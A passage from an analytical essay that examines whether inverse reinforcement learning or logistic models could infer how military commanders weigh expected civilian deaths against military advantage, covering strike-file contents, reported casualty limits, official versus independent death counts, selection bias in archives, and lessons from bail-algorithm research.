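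as large as possible. The first term is the expected reward and the other two are the entropy. Setting the slope to zero gives R = ln(q / (1 − q)), so R is the logarithm of the odds of approval. Kang proves the general result for any number of options.

For a single approve-or-refuse decision, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning adds nothing to a logistic regression on the same variables. Economists have used this kind of model since the 1970s. A defence ministry could start with a spreadsheet of scored files and a standard statistics package.

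Economists interpret the randomness differently. They assume that each decision-maker always picks the best option but knows things the analyst cannot see. For example, a commander who refused at A = 3 and H = 5 may have taken a call from a pilot who saw a school bus. In the maximum-entropy version, the commander's choice is itself partly random. A military lawyer would care which version is correct, since the first commander is using good information and the second is being arbitrary. But Kang shows that with matching technical settings the two versions predict exactly the same data, so nobody could tell from the files alone which is true.

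The answer can also depend on how the analyst lists the options. Suppose R is zero, so approval and refusal are equally likely. If the analyst splits approval into two nearly identical plans, one using an aircraft's left-hand bomb and the other its right-hand bomb, the formula gives each of the three options a probability of one third. Listing approval as two options has raised the probability of a strike from a half to two-thirds.

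### When the commander can wait

Commanders can often wait instead of immediately choosing whether to strike. If civilians are likely to leave a building by evening, a commander can keep watching and decide later. Her decision to wait depends on what she expects to happen next. Inverse reinforcement learning is more useful here than an ordinary regression because it models how expected future outcomes affect the current choice.

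Under the same invented weights, a commander who must decide now on a target scored 4 with 9.5 expected deaths is equally likely to strike or refuse. If she can instead wait an hour, there is a 50% chance that most of the civilians leave and the forecast falls to two deaths, and a 50% chance that the target drives away. For simplicity, the example assumes that the delay itself does no harm and that she must strike or refuse when the hour ends.

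The calculation works backwards from the later decision. If the civilians leave, striking has a reward of −1 + 4.8 − 0.8 = 3, and refusing has a reward of zero. The value of having that choice is

ln(e^3 + e^0) ≈ 3.05,

slightly more than the reward of the better option. If the target drives away, the value is zero. Waiting is therefore worth half of 3.05, or about 1.52, while striking now and refusing now are each worth zero. The same exponential formula gives a 70% chance that she waits, a 15% chance that she strikes now and a 15% chance that she refuses. In longer sequences, the value of each situation depends on the values of the situations that may follow it, and the computer has to solve for them all together.

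The commander's chance of approving an immediate strike has fallen from 50% to 15%, although her values haven't changed. An analyst who treated the wait as a refusal, with b and wA held fixed, would need a wH of about 0.58 instead of 0.4 to explain a 15% approval rate at 9.5 deaths. The estimated trade-off would fall from three deaths per step to about two, making the commander's limit seem stricter than it is.

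The sequential method corrects this, but using it requires knowing what she expected. Analysts usually assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the real frequencies. Rawat and Rust describe this as a strong assumption, and it seems especially strong in war. If intelligence staff had told her that the civilians were 80% likely to leave, when the true figure was 50%, she would wait more often than the model predicts. The fitted weights could then overstate her concern for civilians. It would help if the files recorded the forecasts for both an immediate strike and an hour's delay.

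The 2008 method also fits this problem poorly. Ziebart and colleagues handle uncertain outcomes with an approximation that assumes the uncertainty has little effect on behaviour. That is reasonable for a taxi on a known road network, but a commander waits because she doesn't know who will leave. Rawat and Rust note that the original version favours risky choices when outcomes are uncertain, and that Ziebart and others corrected this in 2010 with maximum causal entropy. The corrected method uses the backward calculation above.

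### What carries over to new situations

For a single decision, copying commanders' choices and inferring their objectives can produce the same formula. The logistic model makes the same predictions whether an analyst treats it as a summary of what commanders did or claims that its weights describe what they were trying to achieve. The predictions begin to differ once the model separates what a commander wants from what she expects to happen.

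Suppose the force in the waiting example loses most of its surveillance drones. After an hour's wait, there is a 10% chance that the target is still there with the civilians gone, and a 90% chance of losing it. A system that had copied the old decisions from data with no column for the chance of losing a target would still give waiting a 70% probability. A system that had inferred the objective could keep the weights and recalculate with the new chances. Waiting is now worth about 0.3, so its probability falls to 40%, and the probability of an immediate strike doubles to 30%.

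Inferred objectives are expected to carry over better than copied policies, mainly because a policy can fail when the environment changes. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) gives an example in which a policy copied from one environment and applied unchanged in another can behave quite meaninglessly. Ng and Russell called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*.

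Rawat and Rust describe a test with a simulated four-legged "ant". One program learned to imitate an expert's way of walking. Another tried to separate the underlying reward from the effects of the body it had trained with. When the researchers disabled two of the legs, the imitator failed completely, while the reward learned by the second program allowed the ant to develop a new crawling gait. The result supports the general idea, but the mathematical guarantee behind the second program applies only if the outcome of each action is certain and the reward depends only on the situation, not on the action taken. Neither condition holds for strikes, because their outcomes are uncertain and the reward has to distinguish approving a strike from refusing it in the same situation.

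Copying can still work if the old files contain enough variation. If the files recorded good surveillance in some months and poor surveillance in others, a rule copied from them could include commanders' tendency to wait less when they are likely to lose the target. Inferring the objective matters most for changes without a precedent. In Rawat and Rust's example, Denmark's very high tax on new cars had varied too little for economists to estimate the effect of a cut from past changes, so they estimated what car buyers wanted and simulated their choices under lower taxes.

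Researchers disagree about how far learned weights can transfer to new settings. *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) treats transfer as the advantage of inverse reinforcement learning over copying, but requires the old data to be informative about the situations that matter in the new setting. Files from a desert campaign with hardly any civilians near the targets would reveal little about how the same commanders would weigh fifteen expected civilian deaths in a city. *BC-IRL* (2023) describes it as unclear whether the maximum-entropy method learns rewards that generalise to new starting points and goals. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) goes further, finding that within its framework, none of the standard models of behaviour can guarantee that a learned reward will still recommend the right actions when the effects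 of those actions change. Transfer is difficult partly because different weights can explain the same decisions.

An armed force could test the claim on its own records if its circumstances had changed partway through a campaign, for instance when new drones arrived. Analysts would fit both kinds of model to the earlier decisions and compare how well each predicts the later ones. The same panel would have to score the targets from both periods, without knowing the decisions. Otherwise a change in the scoring could be mistaken for a change in how the commanders decided.

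## What records of strikes exist, and are there enough?

Fitting any of these formulas requires files that show the forecast harm, the anticipated advantage and the decision. Armed forces with large targeting staffs have many such files but keep nearly all of them secret. Most public records are reviews opened after someone reported civilian deaths. They cover what went wrong in detail but contain little about why the commander considered the expected harm acceptable. Full access would not solve the problem either, because most files are probably easy approvals, which reveal little about how commanders weigh harm against advantage.

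### What a strike file contains

A file on a planned strike normally covers the intelligence behind the target, the weapon, the aiming point, the timing, the estimates, the legal advice and the decision. The collateral damage estimate is the most numerical part. Under the American method, staff check which civilian buildings stand within the weapon's radius of effect. If there are any, they try a smaller bomb, a different fuse or another angle of attack. They estimate casualties only if a building is still at risk, using its size, its purpose and the number of people likely to be inside at that time of day. The file on a strike against a truck in open desert may therefore contain no casualty estimate. An analyst would probably enter zero, although the commander may have seen some risk of hitting a passer-by.

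Forecasts are especially hard when something near the target can explode. According to ProPublica's *Empty Seat*, a 2015 airstrike on a car-bomb factory in Iraq set off a nearby munitions depot and killed at least 70 civilians, and the Netherlands later accepted responsibility for the strike. Only the file can show what the commander forecast.

Files tend to omit the reasons for the final judgement. The lawyer's advice may be one line calling the strike proportionate, and the commander's answer may be just a signature. Suppose two commanders each refuse a strike with a military advantage rated 4 and six expected civilian deaths. One thinks six deaths are too many, and the other needs the aircraft elsewhere. An analyst who doesn't know their reasons will count both refusals as evidence of concern for civilians, though the second should be left out.

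Court judgments could have filled part of this gap, since judges have to give reasons, but there are very few. Aaron Fellmeth, a law professor at Arizona State University, writes in *The Proportionality Principle in Operation* (*Israel Law Review*) that the proportionality rule has been enforced so rarely as to cast doubt on its force as an international legal standard. He also examines the limits of empirical research into how states apply the rule and argues for more transparency.

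### Casualty limits in different conflicts

An analyst also needs to know the non-combatant casualty value in force at the time, because it determines who made the decision recorded in the file. Most of the figures below come from three writers. R. Scott Adams, a US military officer, gave two American values in a 2017 article in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, and the political scientist Mathias Delori gave another in 2020. Yuval Abraham reported the Gaza figures in *+972 Magazine* in April 2024, relying on unnamed military sources.

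| Conflict | Reported value | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 invasion | 30 | Adams |
| Iraq war, high-value targets | 29 | Delori |
| Afghanistan, 2009 | 1 | Adams |
| Gaza, junior Hamas operatives | 15 to 20 | Abraham |
| Gaza, senior operatives | up to 100 | Abraham |
| Gaza, one particularly senior operative | 300 | Abraham |

The two Iraq figures probably describe the same rule, with 29 as the most deaths a commander could accept alone and 30 as the number that required a call to higher headquarters. Adams links the high figure to the low priority given to central control of targeting early in the invasion. The fall from 30 to 1 therefore mainly shows that senior officials wanted to take more of the decisions themselves, not that American commanders came to value a civilian life thirty times as much.

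The Gaza figures rise with the rank of the target, so they look more like a weighting. If they are accurate, the Israeli military was prepared to accept at least five times as many civilian deaths for a senior operative as for a junior one. But they come from anonymous sources, and nobody outside the military can check them against the orders or the files. They would also describe a policy set from above. If an officer approved every strike under a fixed limit, we could learn the limit from his decisions, but little about how he would have weighed the cases himself.

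A low value also limits what can be learned from each headquarters' decisions. If a local commander must refer every strike with one or more expected deaths, then all the decisions she makes alone have forecasts close to zero, and even ten thousand of them would not show how she would weigh five deaths. The difficult strikes go to a few senior people, who may have other priorities. Staff who want to avoid the delay of referral also have a reason to produce forecasts just under the limit. An analyst could check for this by looking for a cluster of forecasts there.

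Recent American files may not contain this number. Frank Wolfe reported in *Defense Daily* in 2021 that the Pentagon had removed it from its doctrine in 2018.

### What has become public

The commands that carry out strikes generally hold the files and keep them secret. Secrecy protects intelligence sources and conceals limits on civilian casualties, which an enemy could exploit by surrounding a target with civilians. It also prevents outside researchers from fitting their own models. In the Dutch case, the public did not learn until 2019 which country was responsible.

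The largest public collection is The New York Times' *The Civilian Casualty Files*, which contains more than 1,300 American reports on alleged civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. The newspaper obtained them through lawsuits and freedom-of-information requests that began in March 2017. Lawyers from the Reporters Committee (2022), a press-freedom group, represented the journalist Azmat Khan in the lawsuits. The reports total about 5,400 pages, or roughly four pages each, which leaves little room for a commander's reasoning.

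Two cases that The New York Times took from the files show how misleading the files could be as training data. In November 2015, American forces in Ramadi watched a man drag an "unknown heavy object" into a fighting position. They struck the building, but the object was a child, who died. In another case, they attacked a car they believed was carrying a bomb. It was carrying a family fleeing the fighting, and the strike killed seven civilians.

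If the commander in the second case expected no civilian deaths, the correct entry for expected harm is zero. Entering seven would make it look as though he had accepted seven deaths in exchange for one car. The file records an easy decision based on bad intelligence. It can help people prevent such mistakes, but it is almost no evidence of how he weighed civilian life.

The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026) describes the current review process, in which reviewers decide whether an American operation "more likely than not" caused civilian casualties. (The US Department of Defense has used "Department of War" as a second name since September 2025.) The department lists six purposes for the reviews, including finding causes, learning lessons and responding to the people harmed, but not deciding whether the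 expected harm was excessive.

The files also don't represent the air war as a whole. Gulf News' *Pentagon documents reveal ‘deeply flawed’ US air war* reports more than 50,000 American air strikes in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria over five years. Most of those strikes had no casualty review, and strikes that commanders refused could not have had one.

*The Civilian Casualty Files* (Khan, 2021) reports that military officials admitted they had never analysed the assessments together to look for patterns. Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian harm, has provisionally matched declassified assessments with its own incident records by date and place. The matched records help to show what happened after a strike, but they still lack the commander's forecast and the value he placed on the target.

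### How far official and independent counts differ

Counts of the dead are needed to check whether forecasts were accurate. Suppose the forecasts for a hundred strikes add up to 60 deaths. If official reviews find 65, the forecasts look accurate. But if 100 people actually died, the forecasts were far too low, and a learned weighting of three forecast deaths per step of advantage corresponds to about five actual deaths. Official and independent counts often differ by this much or more.

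In 2025, the United States bombed Yemen's Houthi movement for several weeks. The Department of War attributes 153 civilian deaths and 243 injuries to three of those strikes. The Yemen Data Project, an independent monitor, counted at least 238 deaths and 467 injuries in the campaign, according to The Intercept's *Total Whitewash* (2026). Airwars tracked reports of at least 224 deaths. The independent death counts are about one and a half times the official one, but the gap may narrow because another 15 incidents in Yemen were still under review in February 2026.

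The department attributes such gaps partly to differences in method. Its reviewers can use planning data and intelligence that outsiders lack, while some other groups interview people on the ground. In the three Yemen cases, the unit involved did not interview witnesses or visit the sites because the area was contested. Neither side has all the evidence, so an analyst would do better to use a range of deaths in the calculation than a single count.

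Sometimes the dispute is over who counts as a civilian. The Intercept reports that American attacks on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific killed more than 120 people in 2025. The official report attributes no civilian casualties to those operations, which it describes as attacks on "narco-terrorists". A dataset built on the military's classification would record zero civilian deaths for every boat, however carefully the dead were counted.

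The gap was much wider in the war against Islamic State. Khan and a sociologist investigated 103 air strikes in part of northern Iraq and found that one in five had killed a civilian. GIJN's *How the NYT's Pulitzer-Winning Series Exposed Civilian Deaths in the Air War* quotes her as saying this was 31 times the rate the Pentagon claimed, which would make the official rate about one strike in 155. Chance alone could not produce such a large difference in a sample of 103, although the area may not have been typical. Some official reviews also stopped too early. GIJN describes one that reviewers abandoned because they could not find a Mosul neighbourhood called Siha, which Google Maps listed as "Sihah".

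Official figures can also change years later. The 2025 report adds eight deaths from an operation in Iraq in January 2018 and one from a strike in Somalia in April 2018. For the strike near Saada in Yemen, the report's table gives 68 killed and 47 injured, but its text reverses the numbers. The overall total of 153 matches only the table. Thousands of strike files are likely to contain other errors, given that this one went uncorrected in a short report to Congress.

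### The state of American data collection

The United States had begun to build a better system. In August 2022, the Pentagon adopted a plan with 133 actions to reduce and respond to civilian harm, including a shared database with a standard form for reporting incidents. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) found that the database was on course for first use on 1 October 2025, and that the Army had finished three of the five preliminary versions.

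In February 2025, the Army secretary and the Pentagon's acting policy chief separately proposed eliminating or sharply reducing the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, an Army research and training office. In May, the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law requiring the center. *Army Eliminates Office for Minimizing Civilian Deaths on Battlefields (2025)* reported in June that the Army had folded the office into other parts of its bureaucracy. The Army also stopped funding the database, which never came into use.

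The Center still exists, but its staff fell from 40 to nine during 2025, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (2026) reports that staff across the whole programme fell from just under 200 to about two dozen. In April 2026, the Pentagon's policy chief proposed rebuilding it with 70 people. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had not approved this by the end of August, according to *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (Fadel and Bowman, 2026).

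These cuts mainly affect what the military learns after a strike. Commands presumably still keep the files in which they approve attacks, but without reliable information about the results, nobody can tell whether the forecasts in those files were accurate. In May 2026, the head of Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, told senators that there was one active casualty investigation for the 13,629 munitions used in the war with Iran. Airwars had recorded hundreds of incidents there.

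Finishing the database would have made incidents easier to compare and forecasts easier to check. To learn how commanders weighed harm against advantage, though, an analyst would still need records of the strikes they refused and some account of why.

### Why many files can be little data

Suppose a ministry nevertheless has 10,000 complete files. If the model already gives each strike a 99% chance of approval, then seeing another approval adds very little. Statisticians measure this with Fisher information, which describes how precisely the data can fix a weight. In the logistic model, each file contributes an amount proportional to

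p × (1 − p),

where p is the probability of approval. A routine approval contributes 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, while a decision at even odds contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, about twenty-five times as much. So 10,000 routine files supply 99 units of information, and 400 close ones supply 100.

That comparison assumes that the routine and close files have a similar spread of harm and advantage. They usually won't, since strikes are often routine because few civilians are nearby. If the other weights are already known, a file's contribution to estimating wH, the weight on expected deaths, is p(1 − p) times the square of the expected deaths. In the invented example from the previous section, a strike with an advantage of 4 and one expected death has a 97% chance of approval and contributes about 0.031. With 9.5 expected deaths, the chance of approval is 50% and the contribution is about 22.6. So 10,000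 of these routine files contribute about as much as 14 of the close ones. Files with no expected deaths contribute nothing to estimating wH.

Even 400 close decisions may leave a lot of doubt. Suppose they are divided equally among four combinations:

- an advantage of 3 with 3.5 or 9.5 expected deaths;
- an advantage of 4 with 6.5 or 12.5 expected deaths.

Under the invented weights, commanders approve 77% of the strikes with the lower forecast in each pair and 23% of those with the higher one. The true trade-off is three deaths per step of advantage, but the 95% margin of error is about 1.2 deaths either way, so even a perfectly conducted study could easily produce an estimate of two deaths or four. Halving the margin would take 1,600 files, and a realistic model that also included injuries, homes and the quality of intelligence would need even more.

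Clerical mistakes also distort the records of routine strikes more than those of close decisions. Among 10,000 strikes, each with a 99% chance of approval, there should be about 100 refusals. If clerks enter the wrong decision in one file out of every 200, they will record about 50 approvals as refusals, and a third of the recorded refusals will be false. Among 400 close decisions, the same error rate produces about one false refusal in 200. The swapped figures for Saada suggest that such errors are a realistic worry.

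The number of commanders matters too. If five commanders took 80 decisions each, the 400 files are not 400 separate pieces of evidence about commanders in general. One may be cautious in everything she does. Even with a correlation of only 0.05 between decisions by the same person, the effective sample for estimating commanders' overall readiness to approve is

400 / (1 + 79 × 0.05) ≈ 81.

More files from the same five people would help to describe those five, but would say little about the sixth.

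A ministry could learn more by counting its close decisions than by measuring the size of its archive. It could start by counting the strikes refused mainly because of expected civilian harm, and the people who refused them. If an archive of 10,000 files contains only thirty such refusals, all from two headquarters, there is little point in buying software to learn from the rest.

### Ways of getting more close decisions

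Allies could combine their secret targeting files, but the international group on civilian harm that the United States and the Netherlands founded in 2023 falls far short of that. Its officials share good practice and hear briefings on casualty trends. ProPublica reports that no American delegation attended the group's latest meeting, at NATO headquarters. National practice also varies. Airwars' *New analysis reveals extent of US erosion of civilian protection commitments* found major improvements in the Netherlands in 2025, but classed Britain as "uncommitted" to reducing harm from its own operations.

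Pooling countries' records would provide more close decisions but make it unclear whose weights they reflect. If one country accepts two deaths per step and another accepts four, an analyst might infer three from the combined records, which neither country uses. The analyst could fit separate weights for each country, but would then need enough close decisions from each.

Military exercises are another source. The Department of Defense Inspector General reports that American commands had started to include civilian harm in exercises such as PANAMAX 2024. It also notes that most of the regional and specialist commands have not recently carried out lethal strikes. Exercises may be the only way to see how officers in those commands would decide. Organisers could write more hard cases and give the same one to several teams. But officers may decide differently when no troops are waiting for support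 and no civilians will die, and the organisers' hard cases may differ from those in the next war.

Researchers could also send invented files to officers individually. Twenty officers with twenty files each would produce 400 decisions, and the researchers could design nearly all the files so that officers would be about as likely to approve the strike as to refuse it. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* used invented cases of targeted killings and found that legal experts' judgements did respond to legally relevant facts, so the method can detect some of what matters. Refusing an invented strike still has no military consequences, but mixing in some real files, without the original decisions, would give a rough measure of how much this affects officers' answers. If officers refuse half of the real strikes that commanders approved, either the imagined setting has changed their answers or the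 files leave out something the commanders knew.

The easiest improvement would be to add a line to the approval form. A commander who approves a strike at two expected deaths could write down the number at which she would have refused. In the logistic model, an easy approval with an honest answer would be slightly more informative than a close decision, and more informative than thirty easy approvals without that answer. The answer would be less reliable than a real refusal, because she has not had to act on it. She may also write a low number because she knows that a prosecutor or a journalist could later read the form.

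## How does the way strikes are selected distort the record?

Staff can drop a high-harm strike before it reaches the commander. If the archive starts with the proposals the commander received, it misses the caution staff showed earlier. A formula fitted to that archive will probably give civilian harm less weight than the force as a whole did.

### Where proposed strikes disappear

The Pentagon's manual on joint targeting, *JP 3-60* (2018), sets out the American procedure for planned strikes. Analysts nominate a possible target and start an electronic folder on it. When the folder meets a set standard, the target becomes a candidate, and a board checks it against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. Targets that pass go on a list, and the air, land and other components nominate the ones they want to attack in the next planning period. Planners match weapons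 to targets, estimate the collateral damage from each weapon, and bring the commander a ranked draft list.

Some potential strikes are dropped before anyone opens a target folder, so they never enter the record. An analyst who knows that headquarters refuses any strike with more than two expected civilian deaths has little reason to nominate a command post in an apartment block. Or she asks a lawyer informally whether the strike would be approved, he says no, and neither writes it down. The manual doesn't describe such conversations, but they probably happen in any office with a slow formal procedure.

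Other proposed strikes leave a folder that is easy to misread. A draft list may contain more targets than the force can attack, so planners draw a "cut line" where they expect resources to run out. Targets below the line usually go unattacked because of the shortage, regardless of the harm an attack would have caused. Counting them as refusals could bias the learned weights in either direction. If city targets need scarce precision bombs, many of them will fall below the line and the commander will look more protective of civilians than she is. If the targets below the line are mostly remote and unimportant, she will look less protective than she is.

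The commander's decision may also be coarser than the approve-or-refuse choice on each strike that the formulas assume. Under *JP 3-60*, she approves, rejects or modifies a draft list of targets, so one signature could cover sixty targets even if she examined only three closely.

Redesigning a strike hides more, because planners normally prepare several weapon options for each target and the folder may keep only the final one. Keeping all the options would help, but a switch to a smaller bomb doesn't show that anyone judged the larger one disproportionate. Article 57 also requires attackers to take feasible precautions to reduce harm, so planners should make the switch even if the larger bomb would have been proportionate.

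Urgent strikes are the least documented. The manual accepts that staff may describe a target that appears without warning in less detail than a planned one. If a drone operator watches a truck for ten minutes and rejects it as a target because children are climbing on it, there may be no file on that decision, even though it concerned civilian harm.

### One thousand possible strikes

In an invented example, a headquarters has 1,000 possible strikes, 600 with low expected harm and 400 with high. Advisers drop 300 of the high-harm strikes before any file exists, and the commander decides the rest, so the record includes only 100 of the 400 high-harm strikes.

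| | Low harm | High harm |
|---|---|---|
| Possible strikes | 600 | 400 |
| Dropped by advisers | 0 | 300 |
| Decided by the commander | 600 | 100 |
| Approved | 540 | 70 |
| Approval rate in the files | 90% | 70% |
| Approval rate over the whole process | 90% | 17.5% |

In a logistic model with one column for harm (low or high), the weight on harm is the gap between the two groups' log-odds of approval. Low-harm strikes have odds of 9 to 1, or log-odds of 2.20. High-harm strikes in the files have odds of 70 to 30, or log-odds of 0.85, so the gap is 1.35. Over the whole process, high-harm strikes have odds of 70 to 330, or log-odds of −1.55, so the gap is 3.75. The weight estimated from the files is therefore too small by a factor of about 2.8.

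If the weight on advantage were estimated correctly, a true trade-off of three expected deaths per step of advantage would appear to be more than eight. Software built on that estimate would recommend strikes that this headquarters would normally have abandoned.

However, 3.75 is the headquarters' weight, and the commander's own weight may be different. If the advisers dropped the 300 strikes for reasons unrelated to anything she would have cared about, she would have approved 70% of those too, and her own weight would be 1.35, as the files show. If they dropped the strikes they expected her to refuse, she might have approved only 60 of the 300. Her approval rate for high-harm strikes would then be 130 out of 400, or 32.5%, and her weight would be 2.93. A ministry therefore has to decide whether it wants to learn the commander's judgement or the headquarters' before it can measure the error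 in the files.

The selection would distort the record less if the advisers screened strikes using only facts that the model also has. If they dropped every strike with more than ten expected deaths and an advantage below 4, the remaining files could still show correctly how the commander decides the strikes she sees, but they would contain nothing about the strikes the advisers dropped. The greater distortion comes when the advisers rely on facts that the columns leave out, such as a poor video feed or a remark the commander made last week.

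Missing refusals do not always distort the weight. Suppose nobody had dropped any strikes informally, but clerks later lost half of all the refusals, regardless of harm. The files would contain 540 approvals and 30 refusals for low-harm strikes, and 70 approvals and 165 refusals for high-harm ones. Both approval rates would be too high, but the gap in log-odds would still be 3.75, because halving the refusals doubles the odds of approval in both groups. In the main example, the weight is distorted because every low-harm refusal stays in the files but only one in eleven high-harm refusals does.

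### When only approvals survive

Some archives, like the public casualty reviews, contain no refusals. A logistic model can't estimate proportionality weightings from them, because when every decision is an approval, raising b, the general readiness to approve, always improves the fit, and the data are perfectly consistent with a commander who would approve any strike.

Suppose the approved strikes have between zero and five expected deaths. The commander may never have received a proposal with more than five, so her limit could be six or sixty. The archive shows that she accepted five at least once, but not the most she would have accepted.

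An analyst could partly correct for this selection with outside knowledge of which strikes were possible. In the example, 70 of the 610 approved strikes are high-harm, or about 11%. If she somehow knew that 40% of the possible strikes were high-harm, she could work out that a high-harm strike was about a fifth as likely to be approved as a low-harm one. She would also need to know the total number of possible strikes to tell approval rates of 90% for low-harm strikes and 17.5% for high-harm ones from rates of 45% and 8.75%.

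The taxi data from the earlier section on computing weights have the same gap, because nobody recorded the routes that drivers rejected. Ziebart and colleagues could fill it from the road map, which contains every route a driver might have taken. A list of validated targets could serve roughly the same purpose for planned strikes. But a driver can take only one route, while a commander can often attack two targets on the same day. An analyst would have to assume that the commander was choosing among the targets and left some alone because she preferred the others, when she may just have run out of aircraft.

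### The outcomes nobody sees

Refused strikes cause a second problem even when the files are complete, because nobody finds out how many people they would have killed. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A "label" is the outcome a system learns to predict, and an earlier decision determines which cases have one. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data used to evaluate a new system therefore come from the decision process it is meant to improve.

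A system that only predicts what commanders decide doesn't need to know how rejected strikes would have turned out. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) shows this in simulations modelled on hotline workers who decide which reports of child maltreatment to pursue. When the outcomes of the rejected reports were missing, every method that used outcomes performed worse. The model trained only to predict the workers' decisions was unaffected, because it still had a decision for every report. A strike archive won't have a decision for every proposal if advisers dropped some without recording them.

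Outcomes matter for checking the collateral damage estimates on which the weighting rests, but selection can make a method that is accurate on average seem to underestimate deaths. Suppose 200 strikes would each kill four civilians, and the method forecasts two deaths for half of them and six for the other half. Its average forecast is correct. The commander approves the strikes forecast at two and refuses those forecast at six. The approved strikes each kill four civilians, twice the forecast. If an analyst then doubles every estimate, the estimates for the approved strikes become correct, but those for the refused strikes rise from six to twelve, three times the true figure.

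The error can also make a circumstance that commanders treat as dangerous appear to reduce risk. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) studies training data that contain an outcome only if a biased decision-maker took a particular action. In its basic model, the more biased the decision-maker is against a group, the more the resulting algorithm favours that group. Something similar could happen with strikes near schools. If commanders approve these strikes only when they have excellent intelligence, the few they approve will tend to go well. A forecasting program that has no data on intelligence quality may then learn that a nearby school makes a strike safer.

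### What the bail studies did

Most of the research on this problem concerns bail. An American judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, partly by predicting whether he will come back to court. If she jails him, nobody learns whether he would have come back.

Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a way round this in 2017, called contraction. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes it as relying on the cases where people disagree. Suppose two judges each see 1,000 similar defendants, and one releases 900 while the other releases 700. An algorithm ranks the lenient judge's 900 by risk and jails the riskiest 200, which leaves 700 people whose behaviour is on record. If 84 of them miss court, compared with 105 of the 700 the strict judge released, the algorithm has done better at the same release rate. The comparison doesn't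 use outcomes for anyone the lenient judge jailed.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used the near-random assignment of cases to judges in New York City to compare an algorithm with the judges. In simulated policies, crime fell by up to 24.7% with no change in the number of people jailed, or jailing fell by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. The researchers acknowledge that judges may care about more than the outcome the algorithm predicts.

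A judge who disagrees with an algorithm may have different priorities, or may have noticed something in the courtroom that isn't in the data. Rambachan proves in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2022; final version 2024) that these explanations can't be ruled out without further assumptions. If every recorded fact may affect what the judge wants, or if the missing outcomes could take any value, any pattern of decisions is consistent with accurate predictions.

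His test therefore adds two restrictions. First, some facts must affect only the judge's prediction. She might, for example, be more lenient towards young people as a matter of policy, but treat a record of missed court dates purely as evidence of risk. Second, comparing judges must put limits on the missing outcomes. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants, and 18 of those fail to appear. If all 100 were released, between 18 and 28 would fail to appear. Strict judges who receive similar defendants release 70 of every 100, and nine of those fail to appear. Between nine and 19 of the 30 they jail would therefore have failed to appear if released, a rate of 30% to 63%.

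A judge has then made a mistake if, among defendants of the same race and age, she releases a group with a 40% failure rate while jailing a group whose rate can't be above 30%. This is a mistake however harsh or lenient she is, because she should jail the riskier group first.

Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, applied the test to the 25 busiest judges, each with at least 5,000 cases. After correcting for testing many judges at once, they found that at least 20% made systematic mistakes. These judges reacted too little to differences in risk. The largest errors all involved the defendants with the lowest or highest predicted risk, and every judge passed when the test covered only defendants in the middle of the range.

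In the 1,000-strike example, the commander would also seem to react too little, in her case to expected deaths, even if she had made no mistake. The New York researchers could see much more of the process. Their data began with 1,460,462 arrests, of which 758,027 led to a release decision, and they knew why the rest did not. Some, for instance, had ended at the first hearing. A comparable strike archive would have to include every target that anyone considered.

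Rambachan's estimates also give less reason to expect large gains from automation. Letting an algorithm decide only the extreme cases on which judges made mistakes never did worse than the judges on his worst-case measure of social welfare, and improved it by up to 20%. Replacing the judges completely could reduce it by up to 25%, depending on how society weighs a missed court date against an unnecessary detention. A later paper on bail, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), found that 90% of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

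None of this transfers easily to the weighting proposal, which has nearly the opposite aim. The bail researchers look for bad predictions while allowing the judge almost any priorities, whereas learning a weighting means inferring the commander's priorities, which requires assuming a good deal about her predictions.

### Logging every proposal

The obvious remedy is to open a record when someone first suggests a target and keep every later version with the reason for each change. In the example, a one-line entry for each of the 300 dropped strikes would be enough to calculate the 17.5%. American staffs already start a folder when a target is nominated, so planned strikes might require little extra work.

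People can keep their opinions out of a log by talking before they open it, and a lawyer who knows that a court might one day read her entries has a reason to do so. The log would also miss targets that analysts never suggest because they know the targets would be rejected. It would still recover some of the missing cases, and the other remedies work badly without it.

### Statistical corrections

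Economists have long had methods for samples whose cases were not selected at random. A typical selection model uses one equation to predict whether a strike reaches the commander and another to predict her decision, and it allows for hidden facts that affect both. For example, if good video made both the advisers and the commander more willing to go ahead, the model can in principle detect the link and adjust the weights.

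*Inference on High Dimensional Selective Labeling Models* (2024) extends this approach to bail, where both the decision and the outcome are yes-or-no. For strikes, the analyst would need some record of the proposals that did not reach the commander, and a variable that affected whether a proposal reached her without affecting her decision. The number of lawyers on duty might qualify, if a short-staffed legal office forwards fewer proposals. But the office may be short-staffed because the whole headquarters is overwhelmed, in which case the commander is probably deciding differently too. Without such a variable, the correction depends heavily on the assumed shape of the equations.

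Reweighting is simpler. If one high-harm proposal in four reaches the commander, each one in the files counts four times. In the example, the approval rate stays at 70%, now 280 approvals out of 400. Reweighting helps only if the proposals that reached the commander resemble the ones that didn't. It can't correct for a type of strike that never reaches the commander, because the files contain no cases to reweight.

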